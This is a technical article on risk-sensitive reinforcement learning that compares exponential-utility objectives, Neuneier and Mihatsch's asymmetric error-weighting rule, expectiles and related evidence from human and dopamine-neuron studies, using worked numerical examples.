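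The safe-or-risky example takes one line to solve. Suppose that playing safe for ever is best, so that the ordinary state is worth 0. The next state after a risky action is then worth −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. This is the single gamble of the previous section, whose entropic value at β = 0.1 is −53.99. The risky action is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 × (−53.99) = −47.59

and the safe action is worth 0, which confirms the supposition. These are also the values that Thoppe and colleagues report. The nested agent plays safe at every step whenever β is above about 0.0021, while the static agent starts gambling eventually at any β.

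The imaginary opponent that distorts the agent's model helps to explain the contrast. Under either objective, the opponent can change the transition probabilities at every step and incurs a penalty for each change. The static objective discounts the damage from a change but not the penalty, so the opponent has little reason to distort late steps. The nested objective discounts both, so the opponent has as much reason to distort the model at step 100 as at step 1, and the agent has as much reason to guard against it.

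### Nested and static values differ

The nested solution doesn't in general equal the exponential utility of the total discounted return, although a theorem in the May 2026 version of Thoppe and colleagues' paper states that it does. If the two were always equal, the nested equation would solve the static problem for stationary policies, and the choice between the two objectives would hardly matter.

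They compare the nested objective at β with the static objective at β/γ, so that both use β for the first random move. Let Z be e^(−(β/γ) × R), where R is the return from the next step onwards. Discounting multiplies R by γ, which raises Z to the power γ. For each possible next state and action, the static objective uses the mean of Z^γ, while the nested equation for a fixed policy uses the γ-th power of the mean of Z. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never larger than the second, and the two are equal only if Z does not vary.

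This inequality shows that, for the same policy, the nested value is never above the static one, which is half of the theorem. The other half would need the reverse inequality. The published argument substitutes one bound into another and repeats the step ("Continuing in this way"), but the substitution treats a power of a mean as if it were no larger than a mean of powers.

The safe-or-risky example is enough to show the gap:

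| Policy | β | Static value at β/γ | Nested value at β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | any | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble once, then always safe | 0.1 | −47.59 | −47.59 |
| Always gamble | 0.1 | −51.48 | −53.58 |
| Always gamble | 0.003 | 0.19 | −0.43 |

The values agree for a single gamble because nothing random remains after the first move. More generally, the two objectives agree for a policy when its remaining return is certain once the agent knows the next state and action. They also agree at γ = 1, provided the values are finite, and both approach the ordinary average as β goes to zero. When later moves are random too, the objectives usually differ, and the difference can affect decisions. In the last row, at β = 0.003, the static objective ranks gambling for ever above playing safe for ever, while the nested objective reverses the order.

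*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the earlier paper, treats the objectives as distinct. It calls the nested objective a "Bellman-compatible surrogate" and credits the earlier paper with showing that the two can rank stationary policies differently. It also quotes a bound for problems with no negative rewards in which every stationary policy eventually reaches a final, absorbing state. In these problems, the gap between the best nested and static scores, measured on the exponential scale, is at most 1 − γ times the longest average time to reach that state.

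This bound offers little assurance against disasters. The safe-or-risky example fails both conditions, because the bad state has negative rewards and an agent that always plays safe never reaches it. Even where the conditions hold, the bound is useful only if tasks usually end in far fewer steps than the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ). When no reward is negative, scores on the exponential scale lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative.

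### What each objective allows

The static objective is easier to interpret because it ranks policies by the distribution of their total discounted returns. The previous section's guarantee against a wrong model therefore carries over directly. However, the agent needs a policy that changes with time, and it may later take risks that it refuses now.

The nested objective gives a policy that is easy to store and doesn't change when the agent recalculates. But the objective doesn't correspond to any single utility function of the total return. Defourny and colleagues object more generally that recursive criteria give the agent no clear target for the distribution of its return. Anyone who wants to know the probability of a very poor total return under a nested policy has to calculate it separately.

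Nested values also depend on when the agent learns of a loss, even if it can do nothing about it. Suppose the agent will lose 100 two steps from now with probability 0.01. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this prospect is worth −43.7 if the agent finds out only when the loss arrives, but −39.7 if it finds out one step earlier. A nested agent would therefore give up about 4 units of reward for early news it can't use. The static value is −35.2 in both cases. Economists have long studied such preferences as recursive utility. Some consider a preference for early news reasonable in people, but it is less clear why a designer would want to build it into a machine.

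A third possibility is to reinterpret γ. *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, cites a discussion by Whittle in which the right treatment of discounting depends on what the discount represents. If it represents a probability of 1 − γ that the task ends after each step, rewards keep their full size until the end. A version of Howard and Matheson's equation applies, and β does not shrink. But the scores can again become infinite. In the safe-or-risky example, the bad state would be worth minus infinity at any β above about 0.0105, and the agent would refuse the risky action no matter how small the probability of a fall or how large the reward.

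## Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule: weighting disappointments more than gains

In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch start from the problem that some outcomes are so disastrous that an agent should avoid them even if they are very rare. They worked at Siemens in Munich and had investment decisions in mind. They found fault with each of the criteria available in 1998 and changed Q-learning itself instead.

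Neuneier and Mihatsch had two objections to exponential utility. The best policy under it depends on time, even in a discounted task that never ends, and they thought no model-free algorithm could be formulated for it. A model-free algorithm, such as Q-learning, learns only from observed steps, without first estimating the transition probabilities.

The first objection applies only to the static objective. The nested objective, which Porteus had studied in 1975, has an optimal policy that doesn't change with time.

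The second objection was more serious. Q-learning can learn from single outcomes because each one equals the mean on average. The entropic value, however, requires averaging the exponentiated outcomes before taking the logarithm. If the agent exponentiates a single outcome x and then takes the logarithm, it gets x back, so averaging many such results gives the ordinary mean. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues still called this a longstanding problem in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). García and Fernández name Vivek Borkar's work of 2001 and 2002 as a notable exception, but it concerned average reward per step, without discounting. Thoppe and colleagues published what they describe as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for discounted tasks in 2026, 28 years after the objection.

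Neuneier and Mihatsch also rejected a utility function that subtracts a penalty for variance, because the current state then no longer contains everything the agent needs to decide. They were wary of adding past rewards to the state, partly because it isn't always clear what to add. They considered the worst-case criterion too restrictive for most applications, because it gives full weight to very rare events that in practice never happen.

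That last complaint is in tension with their starting point. They wanted an agent that avoids even very rare disasters, but not one that gives very rare events full weight. Any compromise has to settle how much a disaster's rarity should reduce its weight, and their rule gives a definite answer.

### The rule step by step

The agent computes the same prediction error δ as in Q-learning. Before correcting the estimate, it multiplies δ by a factor that depends on the sign of δ:

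Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (1 − κ × sign(δ)) × δ

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. Pleasant surprises count 1 − κ times as much as in Q-learning, and disappointments count 1 + κ times as much. A positive κ therefore makes the agent avoid risk, and a negative κ makes it seek risk.

In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action's risk-neutral estimate is 0.917. Suppose the agent updates it with a step size α of 0.1 and κ = 0.9. On an uneventful try, δ is +0.908 and the factor is 0.1, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.908, or about 0.009. If the agent falls into the bad state, δ is −89.9 and the factor is 1.9, so the estimate drops by 0.1 × 1.9 × 89.9, or about 17.1, to −16.2. Ordinary Q-learning would have raised the estimate by 0.091 in the first case and lowered it by 9.0 in the second.

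In 100 typical tries, 99 small corrections now add up to +0.9 and one large correction takes away 17.1. The estimate therefore sinks. As it sinks, uneventful tries become more pleasant surprises and a fall becomes less of a disappointment, until the two sides balance. The balance point solves a modified optimality equation:

0 = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (1 − κ × sign(δ)) × δ

Here δ is the error that would follow a move to s′. The equation sets the average pleasant surprise, multiplied by 1 − κ, equal to the average disappointment, multiplied by 1 + κ. When κ is zero, the errors average to zero, which is the ordinary Bellman equation.

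At κ = 1, results that are better than expected have no effect. With a step size of one half, the update lowers the estimate to match any worse result and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which is exactly Heger's Q̂-learning. The equation no longer has a unique solution. The worst-case values solve it, but so do many sets of lower values, because no update ever raises an estimate.

### The value of one gamble

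Suppose a gamble loses L with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. Write −v for its value under the rule. The harmless outcome beats this value by v, and the loss falls short of it by L − v. The balance condition is

(1 − κ) × (1 − p) × v = (1 + κ) × p × (L − v)

and solving for v gives

value = −(1 + κ)pL / [ (1 + κ)p + (1 − κ)(1 − p) ]

For a loss of 100 with probability 0.01 and κ = 0.9, the rule gives a value of −1.9/0.118 ≈ −16.1. The average is −1, and exponential utility at β = 0.1 gave −54.0. Matching the exponential-utility value would require a κ of about 0.983.

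Equivalently, the rule values the gamble at its average, but with the odds of losing multiplied by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so the agent acts as if the true odds of 1 to 99 were 19 to 99, a 16.1% probability of losing.

The economist Faruk Gul had already described this attitude to risk in his 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, in which a person compares each outcome with the value of the gamble itself and minds shortfalls more than they enjoy surpluses. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner with unequal step sizes for good and bad surprises converges to the values in Gul's theory, which statisticians call expectiles.

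Bellini and colleagues also prove that a disappointment-averse value is the lowest average across a set of rival models. Each rival model multiplies the odds of one event by a fixed factor, which is 19 when κ is 0.9. For the gamble, the lowest average comes from raising the odds of losing. The agent is therefore protected if it underestimates those odds, because the true average is at least −16.1 as long as the true odds of losing are no more than 19 times the assumed odds.

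This gives designers a practical way to choose κ, by asking how badly they might have underestimated the odds of a disaster. But an event with an assumed probability of zero gets no weight, as under exponential utility.

The rule has two other advantages over exponential utility. First, doubling every outcome doubles the value, so κ has the same effect whether the designer measures rewards in dollars or in cents. Second, pooling independent copies of the gamble improves the value per copy, which never happens under exponential utility. At κ = 0.9, two independent copies are together worth −28.0, compared with −32.2 for twice the value of one copy. With 1,000 copies, the value per copy is about −1.4.

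### How the rule differs from exponential utility

Neuneier and Mihatsch left the connection between their rule and utility theory for future work. García and Fernández report that Neuneier and Mihatsch's longer 2002 article shows the rule to have the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility. Both criteria range from the average to the worst case. Delétang and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic that produces risk-sensitive policies but has no formal correspondence to entropic values. These descriptions are compatible, because two criteria can have the same limits and still differ between them.

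The next table compares them on three gambles that all lose 1 on average. At β = 0.0475, exponential utility gives the middle gamble the same value as the rule with κ = 0.9.

| Gamble | Value at κ = 0.9 | Entropic value at β = 0.0475 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 10 with probability 0.1 | −6.8 | −1.2 |
| Lose 100 with probability 0.01 | −16.1 | −16.1 |
| Lose 1,000 with probability 0.001 | −18.7 | −855 |

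Under the rule, the value is never worse than 19 times the average loss, because the rule multiplies the odds by at most 19. Making the loss larger and proportionally rarer brings the value closer to −19 but never beyond it. Exponential utility has no such limit, and it penalises the largest loss much more heavily and the smallest one hardly at all.

The rule's caution about small stakes can look extreme. An agent with κ = 0.9 would decline a fair coin toss that wins 18 or loses 1, because it requires a gain of at least 19 for every 1 at risk. It would decline whether the unit was a cent or a million dollars. The exponential agent in the table would accept the bet in cents or single units and become cautious only as the stakes grew.

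Someone worried about catastrophes wants an agent that is especially cautious about ruin. A high κ instead makes the agent reluctant to take ordinary risks, and it increases the weight the agent gives to the odds of ruin by no more than a fixed factor.

In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) treat both criteria as members of one family, in which the agent applies some increasing function to the difference between an outcome and the gamble's value. Neuneier and Mihatsch's function consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so large losses get the same weight per unit as small ones.

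### The safe-or-risky example under the rule

In a task with many steps, the agent applies the rule to every transition. If playing safe for ever is best, the ordinary state is worth 0. A move to the bad state is worth −100, since nothing random happens there and κ has no effect. At κ = 0.9 the risky action is then worth

1 + 0.9 × (−16.1) = −13.5

and the safe action is worth 0, which confirms the assumption. The errors balance as they should. At an estimate of −13.5, an uneventful try is a pleasant surprise of 14.5, and a fall is a disappointment of 75.5. Multiplied by their probabilities and factors, both come to 1.43.

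| κ | Factor on the odds | Value of losing 100 with probability 0.01 | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.917 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −16.1 | −13.5 |
| 0.99 | 199 | −66.8 | −59.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | −95.3 | −84.8 |
| Worst case | no limit | −100 | −89 |

The agent refuses to gamble at any κ above about 0.053. This threshold is low because the original decision was close. The risk-neutral agent would already have played safe at a disaster probability of 1 in 90, so a small increase in the odds is enough to change its choice. The table also shows that most of the movement towards the worst case happens between κ = 0.9 and κ = 1, so a designer who tries only values such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 will see little of it.

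The agent adjusts for risk again at every step, as under the nested exponential objective, so its caution does not fade with time and the best action depends only on the current state. This answers the first of the 1998 objections.

Because Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule repeats its adjustment at every step, an agent that follows it guards much better against disasters that develop in stages than against those that strike at once. Suppose a disaster with a loss of 100 requires two accidents in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. Its total probability is 0.01, as before, but at κ = 0.9 the rule multiplies the odds of each accident by 19, which raises its effective probability from 10% to 67.9%. Without discounting, the prospect is worth −46.1, almost three times as bad as a sudden disaster with the same probability and loss. Exponential utility without discounting gives −54.0 at β = 0.1 in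 both cases. Under Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule, the agent's caution also depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps.

García and Fernández criticise the approach more generally because it distorts the Q-values, which hides the true long-term value of an action. In the example, gambling once and then playing safe for ever returns 0.1 on average and −89 at worst, but the agent's table lists −13.5, which is neither the average nor the worst case. Learning conservative values may also make the agent too pessimistic overall. They add that an event can have a high long-term value and still be fatal in the short term, a danger that reweighting the errors doesn't address. The lost information is the easiest of these problems to fix, because an agent can keep a second table of the ordinary average return of the policy it follows. The pessimism is part of the method, and the coin toss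 shows how severe it can be.

### Convergence, and why it slows down

Neuneier and Mihatsch's main technical result is that the modified equation has a unique solution and that the agent can find it. Suppose first that the probabilities are known. One pass of planning then applies the average update to every entry of the table:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (1 − κ × sign(δ)) × δ

Their lemma compares two different tables before and after such a pass. The largest difference between them shrinks to at most

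1 − α × (1 − |κ|) × (1 − γ)

times its previous size. This number is below 1 whenever κ lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the update is a contraction. As with the nested exponential equation, there is exactly one solution, and planning converges to it from any starting point.

The printed lemma allows any step size α between 0 and 1, but the bound requires α to be no larger than 1/(1 + |κ|). With a larger step, a disappointing result moves the estimate past its target, and the tables can move further apart. The conclusions still hold, because a small enough step size always exists and the step sizes in Q-learning shrink anyway.

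The existing convergence proofs for Q-learning also apply to this rule when the agent learns from experience. An agent that stores its values in a table finds the solution with probability 1 under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. The same holds for problems in which the agent only decides when to stop, if it represents values as weighted sums of fixed features. Neuneier and Mihatsch also give an update for general function approximators, which replaces the ordinary error with the modified one, but their convergence results don't cover this case.

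Greater caution slows learning. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the lemma guarantees that the difference shrinks tenfold after about 45 passes at κ = 0, 460 at κ = 0.9 and 4,600 at κ = 0.99. Neuneier and Mihatsch suggest that a larger step size can make up for some of this, but at κ = 0.9 the step size can't safely exceed 0.53, which is barely above the 0.5 used here.

Because of this slowdown, an agent's estimate stays low long after a bad outcome. In the safe-or-risky example with κ = 0.9 and a constant step size of 0.1, suppose the estimate has reached its correct value of −13.5. One fall lowers it to −27.8, and the next uneventful try raises it by only 0.29. A smaller step size would reduce these swings but slow learning further.

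### What the rule guarantees

A second theorem concerns the policy that the agent ends up with. It compares this policy with the best policy for the average and with the best policy for the worst case. Let G be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the best possible average return and the best possible worst-case return. G is a measure of how much risk the task contains. Let p be the smallest probability, over all states and actions, of the transition to the worst next state. For κ above zero, the two inequalities are

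shortfall in average return ≤ 2κ × γ/(1 − γ) × G

shortfall in worst-case return ≤ (1/p) × (1 − κ)/(2κ) × γ/(1 − γ) × G

The first shortfall vanishes as κ approaches 0, and the second as κ approaches 1. Neuneier and Mihatsch state both inequalities separately for each state and action. The inequalities can fail in that form, because a harmless first action may lead to a state in which the policy does something dangerous. They hold when G and p cover the whole task, as they do here.

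The bounds are very loose. In the safe-or-risky example, G is 89.9 and γ/(1 − γ) is 9. At κ = 0.9, the first inequality limits the loss of average return to about 1,460, and the second limits the worst-case shortfall to about 4,500. All returns in this task lie between −100 and 10, so the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 110. The agent actually loses less than 1 in average return and nothing in the worst case.

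The factor 1/p in the second inequality matters more than the looseness, because it weakens the guarantee as the worst transition gets rarer. With a disaster probability of 0.01, κ has to exceed about 0.997 before the inequality excludes anything. With a probability of one in a million, κ has to be within about one four-millionth of 1.

This isn't just an artefact of a loose proof. When the probability is one in a million, an agent with κ = 0.9 acts as if it were about 19 in a million, and it gambles at every step. Its worst possible return is then −89, although it could have guaranteed itself 0. Neuneier and Mihatsch describe the same relationship when they say that a higher probability of worst-case transitions makes the policy more averse to risk. They don't connect it with their opening demand that an agent should avoid even very rare disasters. For any fixed κ below 1, the rule meets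 that demand only when the probability of disaster is above some threshold.

### The artificial stock market

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on the simulated market in which the worst-case investor never bought stock. In that market, a sudden drop became more likely as the price rose. The state consisted of the current price and whether the investor held stock or cash. Stock earned the relative change in price, weighted by the capital invested, and moving from cash into stock incurred a fixed fee and a variable fee.

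The fees make this a problem of planning over time. Without them, the investor could switch freely at every step and would only need to predict the next price. The other simplification was that the investor's trades did not move the market, so an agent could learn from a record of past prices without risking any money.

The training set had 2,000 data points. On each trial, the algorithm picked a price from the set and an investment state at random and then updated its table. Neuneier and Mihatsch repeated the training for several values of κ and plotted the resulting policies:

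| κ | Policy, compared with smaller κ |
|---|---|
| 0 | Risk-neutral |
| 0.3 | More cautious, but only when holding cash, where buying incurs the fee |
| 0.5 | More cautious still |
| 0.8 | Also more cautious when already holding stock |
| 0.9 | Chooses stock in only five states |
| Worst case | Never chooses stock |

Risk aversion first changes the investor's decisions when they hold cash. They would have to pay a fee to take on risk, so a slight aversion is enough to prevent the purchase.

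For a second test, they chose a starting state in which a sudden drop was very likely in the near future. They simulated 10,000 trajectories from that state for each of three policies, trained with κ at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and compared the distributions of discounted returns. The two cautious policies had fewer losses, and the policy trained at 0.4 had the fewest. The positive returns did not differ significantly. Neuneier and Mihatsch contrast this with utility functions that penalise all variance, which would also discourage unusually large gains.

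Losses fell with no visible sacrifice of gains, but the starting state favours this result. A price drop is imminent there, so staying out of the market forfeits little. In a state where the price is low and likely to rise, the same caution would mean missing gains, and the paper doesn't compare returns from such a state. It also doesn't report the average return at each κ, so a reader can't tell how much return the protection gives up over the whole market.

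A simulated market is a good place to check that an algorithm works as intended, because the experimenters know the true probabilities and can draw as many trajectories as they like. In this one, the policies changed in the right order as κ rose. This result doesn't establish that the method would reduce losses in a real market, where a high price may be a much less reliable warning of a crash. The simulation is also a poor test of protection against catastrophe. Drops were a regular part of the market, so the agent had examples to learn from, and because the price stayed between 1 and 2, a single drop could cost at most half of the capital invested in stock.

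The rule's drawbacks looked worse in a later simulation. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Automated Market-Making* (2019), Mani, Phelps and Parsons applied the rule with κ = 0.8 to a market-maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell. The main danger for a market-maker is trading with people who know more about the asset's true value. Such an informed trader arrived at about 53% of the simulation's steps, and uninformed buyers and sellers arrived at about 13% each. In the remaining steps, the true value jumped up or down. The agent was rewarded for profit and penalised for holding a large inventory and for quoting a wide gap between its buying and selling prices.

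In most cases, the risk-averse market-makers with deterministic policies earned less than the risk-neutral one, as Mani and colleagues had expected. One risk-averse version earned more while keeping its inventory low. But it also differed from the risk-neutral baseline in learning two sets of Q-values to reduce overestimation and in choosing actions at random, with probabilities that rose with their Q-values. The experiment had no risk-neutral agent with the same two changes, so it doesn't show whether κ contributed to the extra profit.

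## Other transformations of the prediction error, and tests on people

Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule multiplies each prediction error by one of two factors, depending on its sign. Shen and colleagues generalise this by passing the error through any increasing function u with u(0) = 0:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × u(δ)

The estimate stops drifting when the transformed errors average to zero:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × u(δ) = 0

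If u is a straight line, the update is ordinary Q-learning, and if u is two straight lines that meet at zero, it is the κ rule. For any increasing u, raising the estimate lowers every transformed error, so if the values of the next states are fixed, only one estimate can make the average transformed error zero.

Shen and colleagues prove that the whole table converges with probability 1 under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes, provided the slope of u stays between two positive numbers. The upper limit stops a single prediction error from having a disproportionate effect, and the lower limit ensures that every nonzero error has some effect. The κ rule meets this condition because its slopes are 1 − κ and 1 + κ.

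Applying the function to prediction errors also changes the effective probabilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, Shen and colleagues define the subjective probability as the one that would make the gamble's average equal to its value under u. With κ = 0.9, a 1% chance of a loss counts as 16.1%, whatever the size of the loss. Under exponential utility with β = 0.1, a 1% chance of losing 10 counts as 1.7%, and a 1% chance of losing 100 counts as 54%.

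Functions that bend in different directions on either side of zero can make small probabilities count as larger than they are. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, u squares each prediction error, keeps its sign, and then halves the positive results. A 1% chance of the worse outcome then counts as 12%, and a 1% chance of the better one as 6.6%. Overestimating small probabilities is a central feature of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Here it results from transforming the errors, without any explicit weighting of probabilities.

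### The κ rule learns an expectile

Let v be the value that the κ rule gives to a random outcome X. Dividing the rule's balance condition by 2 gives

τ × E[max(X − v, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(v − X, 0)], with τ = (1 − κ)/2

The solution is called the τ-expectile of X. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it with an asymmetric squared error, and notes that expectiles generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The ½-expectile is the mean, and κ = 0.9 gives the 5% expectile.

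An expectile depends on the size of a rare loss, which may not affect a quantile at all. For the gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.01, the 5% expectile is −16.1, but the 5% quantile is 0 because the gamble loses nothing 99% of the time.

Bellini and colleagues show how to measure a person's disappointment aversion from a single choice. A person with a given κ values a bet between two outcomes at exactly their midpoint when the probability of the better outcome is (1 + κ)/2. If a designer would trade a sure 50 for a bet on 100 or nothing only when the chance of winning is at least 95%, the designer's κ is 0.9.

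The same asymmetric loss gives more weight to high outcomes when τ is above ½, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Standard machine-learning libraries can optimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent, so an expectile is no harder to train than a mean.

### Exponential errors give the nested value

Now let u(δ) = 1 − e^(−bδ), with b positive. The transformed errors average to zero when

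Σ P(s′ | s, a) × e^(−b(r + γV(s′) − Q)) = 1

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. The factor e^(bQ) is the same for every next state, so it comes out of the sum. Taking logarithms and using the scaling rule for entropic values gives

Q = r + ρ[b](γV(s′)) = r + γ × ρ[bγ](V(s′))

This is the nested equation with β = bγ, so the agent must use b = 0.111 to reproduce the nested value at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action then has a value of −47.59, as before. With b = 0.1, its value would be −43.1.

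Pereira Neto (2023), in *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation at the University of São Paulo, states as a theorem that transforming the errors and transforming the outcomes lead to the same state values. The proof assumes that the iteration converges and derives its limit, so convergence needs a separate proof. Shen and colleagues prove convergence by replacing the extreme parts of the exponential with straight lines. If no reward exceeds R in size, no error at the solution exceeds 2R/(1 − γ) in size, so replacing the exponential only outside that range leaves the solution unchanged. In the example, the range is −200 to 200, and the slope at one end is about 10¹⁹ times the slope at the other, so the proof doesn't guarantee convergence at a useful speed.

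Transforming errors with an exponential function therefore gives the same family of values as transforming outcomes with one. With other functions, the two methods usually give different values. For example, choices depend on wealth under a logarithmic utility of outcomes, but not under transformed errors, because adding c to every outcome always raises the learned value by exactly c.

The equivalence also doesn't extend to the static objective, because an agent with one table and one fixed function u learns nested values. To learn static values from transformed errors, it would need a separate table for each time step and would have to multiply b by γ at each step.

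### Two routes with different stability

The two routes behave very differently during learning. Suppose the estimate for the risky action is 0.917, the step size is 0.1 and b is 0.111. If the agent falls into the bad state, δ is −89.9 and u(δ) is about −21,800. The error route lowers the estimate to about −2,180, although no return in this problem can be below −100. Since u never exceeds 1, each later try raises the estimate by less than 0.1, so the estimate takes more than 21,000 tries to recover.

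The outcome route averages the exponentials of the old estimate and the new outcome, then takes the logarithm, so the new estimate always lies between the old one and the outcome. The same fall lowers the estimate to −68.3, and each uneventful try then raises it by about 0.95.

Pereira Neto compared the error route and the outcome route on a 10-by-10 grid with a river. The agent could walk up the bank to a bridge or swim across and risk being swept over a waterfall, which returned it to the start. Each step had a reward of −1. When the agent knew the probabilities and planned with them, both gave the same policies. Under Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the error route had numerical problems when β was above 0.7, but the outcome route did not.

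With a reward of −100 per step, the outcome route also produced numbers too large for the computer once β exceeded 0.2. Factoring out the largest exponential before adding fixed this, and Q-learning then found a workable policy at every β tested. Replacing the ends of the exponential with straight lines helped the error route under Q-learning in risk-averse settings, but overflows continued when a neural network replaced the table. In planning runs on five grid sizes, the outcome route needed 209 to 766 passes and the error route 148 to 1,471. These problems are small, but judging by the arithmetic of a single fall, the instability would probably be worse with larger losses.

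### A sigmoid in place of two factors

Delétang and colleagues propose a gentler transformation, which multiplies each error by

2 / (1 + e^(βδ))

The factor is about 1 for tiny errors, and approaches 2 for large negative errors and 0 for large positive ones. This is the κ rule with a κ that grows from 0 towards 1 as the size of the error increases.

If outcomes have a normal distribution, the estimate settles at exactly the entropic value, which is the mean minus β/2 times the variance. For every distance d, the normal curve is e^(βd) times as high at d above this value as at d below it. The sigmoid weights the upper error less by the same factor, so the two contributions cancel.

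The result is only approximate for other distributions. Delétang and colleagues ran the rule ten times on 4,000 samples at each of several values of β. The estimates were accurate for normal data. For uniform data they were biased, but still moved in the right direction as β changed.

When a gamble includes a rare disaster, its outcomes are far from normally distributed. For the gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.01, the sigmoid rule at β = 0.1 has two stable resting points, at −2.2 and −99.1, while the entropic value is −54.0. Which one the learner reaches depends on its starting estimate and on chance. With a step size of 0.1, three losses in quick succession can move it from the first to the second. There can be two stable points because the transformed error isn't an increasing function of δ. A very large positive error has less effect than a moderate one, so an estimate that has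 fallen too low may never recover. Shen and colleagues' theorem excludes such functions.

Delétang and colleagues tested their rule by training neural-network agents to reach a reward in a gridworld without stepping into water. At each step, wind had a 50% chance of pushing the agent one square in a random direction. More risk-averse agents spent less time in the water. The most cautious agent took the longest route and failed to reach the reward in some runs. The rule can therefore produce sensible caution when mishaps are frequent and mild, but the test is weak evidence about how it handles rare, severe ones.

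### Unequal learning in people

People may also learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, so psychologists have studied these rules too. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues, in which participants learned the values of stimuli with equal average rewards but different variances. A model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors, which amounts to the κ rule, predicted their choices better than ordinary learning or a curved utility of rewards. People who learned more from negative errors were more averse to risk. Brain signals in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, tracked the prediction errors.

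Later studies differ on whether positive or negative prediction errors usually have more influence. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites several studies in which humans and some animals gave more weight to positive errors, which corresponds to a negative κ and a taste for risk. Vandendriessche and Palminteri (2023), in *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life*, describe a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where university students changed their grade expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* concludes that researchers have not agreed on the direction of the asymmetry.

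Part of the disagreement may come from the models. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found a bias towards positive errors when it assumed constant learning rates (p = 0.00001). When it allowed the rates to change over time, the bias disappeared (p = 0.94). A fitted κ may therefore partly reflect how quickly someone stops learning.

### Expectile-like signals in dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Each neuron has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase. If all the neurons signalled the same prediction error, they would share one reversal point.

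*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the contrary evidence. Reversal points differ between neurons, as does the weight each neuron gives to positive and negative errors. Neurons that favour positive errors tend to have higher reversal points. Researchers could also reconstruct the reward distribution from the neurons' responses. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains how Dabney and colleagues matched this pattern to expectiles in 2020. In effect, each neuron follows the κ rule with its own κ, and together the neurons represent many expectiles of the same distribution. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similarly varied asymmetries in single neurons of the primate prefrontal cortex, both in how strongly they respond to surprises and how fast they learn from them.

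How much people learn from good and bad surprises also seems to depend on dopamine levels. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which patients with Parkinson's disease learned more from negative outcomes when off their medication and more from positive outcomes when on it. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) conjectures that depression suppresses the optimistic neurons, which would leave a pessimistic picture of the future. The paper supports this conjecture with simulations and proposes recordings that could test it.

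The neural evidence makes it plausible that brains learn something like a set of expectiles. It doesn't imply that animals are cautious, because a population with both optimistic and pessimistic neurons represents the whole range of outcomes. How much risk the animal takes depends on how it uses that information.

### An investment game in a brain scanner

Shen and colleagues tested their general scheme on 30 healthy young adults who played a stock-market game. In each of 80 rounds, a player made three decisions to invest between 0 and 3 euros. The size of each investment also determined which market state came next. Consistently large investments followed a path that returned an average of 90 per round, and consistently small ones followed a path that lost an average of 9.75. In the last 60 rounds, 17 players mostly took the first path and 6 the second, while 7 had no clear preference.

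The researchers fitted three models to each player's choices: ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a curved utility of rewards, and Q-learning with a curved function of prediction errors. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The utility model scored 23 points lower than ordinary Q-learning, and the error model scored 500 points lower.

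This strongly favours transforming errors over transforming individual rewards. It is less clear that the fitted curves measure attitudes to risk. The average returns of the two extreme paths differed by about 100, while Shen and colleagues give standard deviations of only 14.9 and 6.9. Even a fairly cautious player who understood the game would have chosen the first path, so some of the small investors may not have worked out how the states were connected.

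The researchers scanned the players' brains during the game with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The error model's Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, but those of ordinary Q-learning did not. Shen and colleagues conclude that the brain needs no separate representation of variance or other measures of risk. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against this in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*. In 41 people, activity in the anterior insula tracked errors in predicting risk itself.

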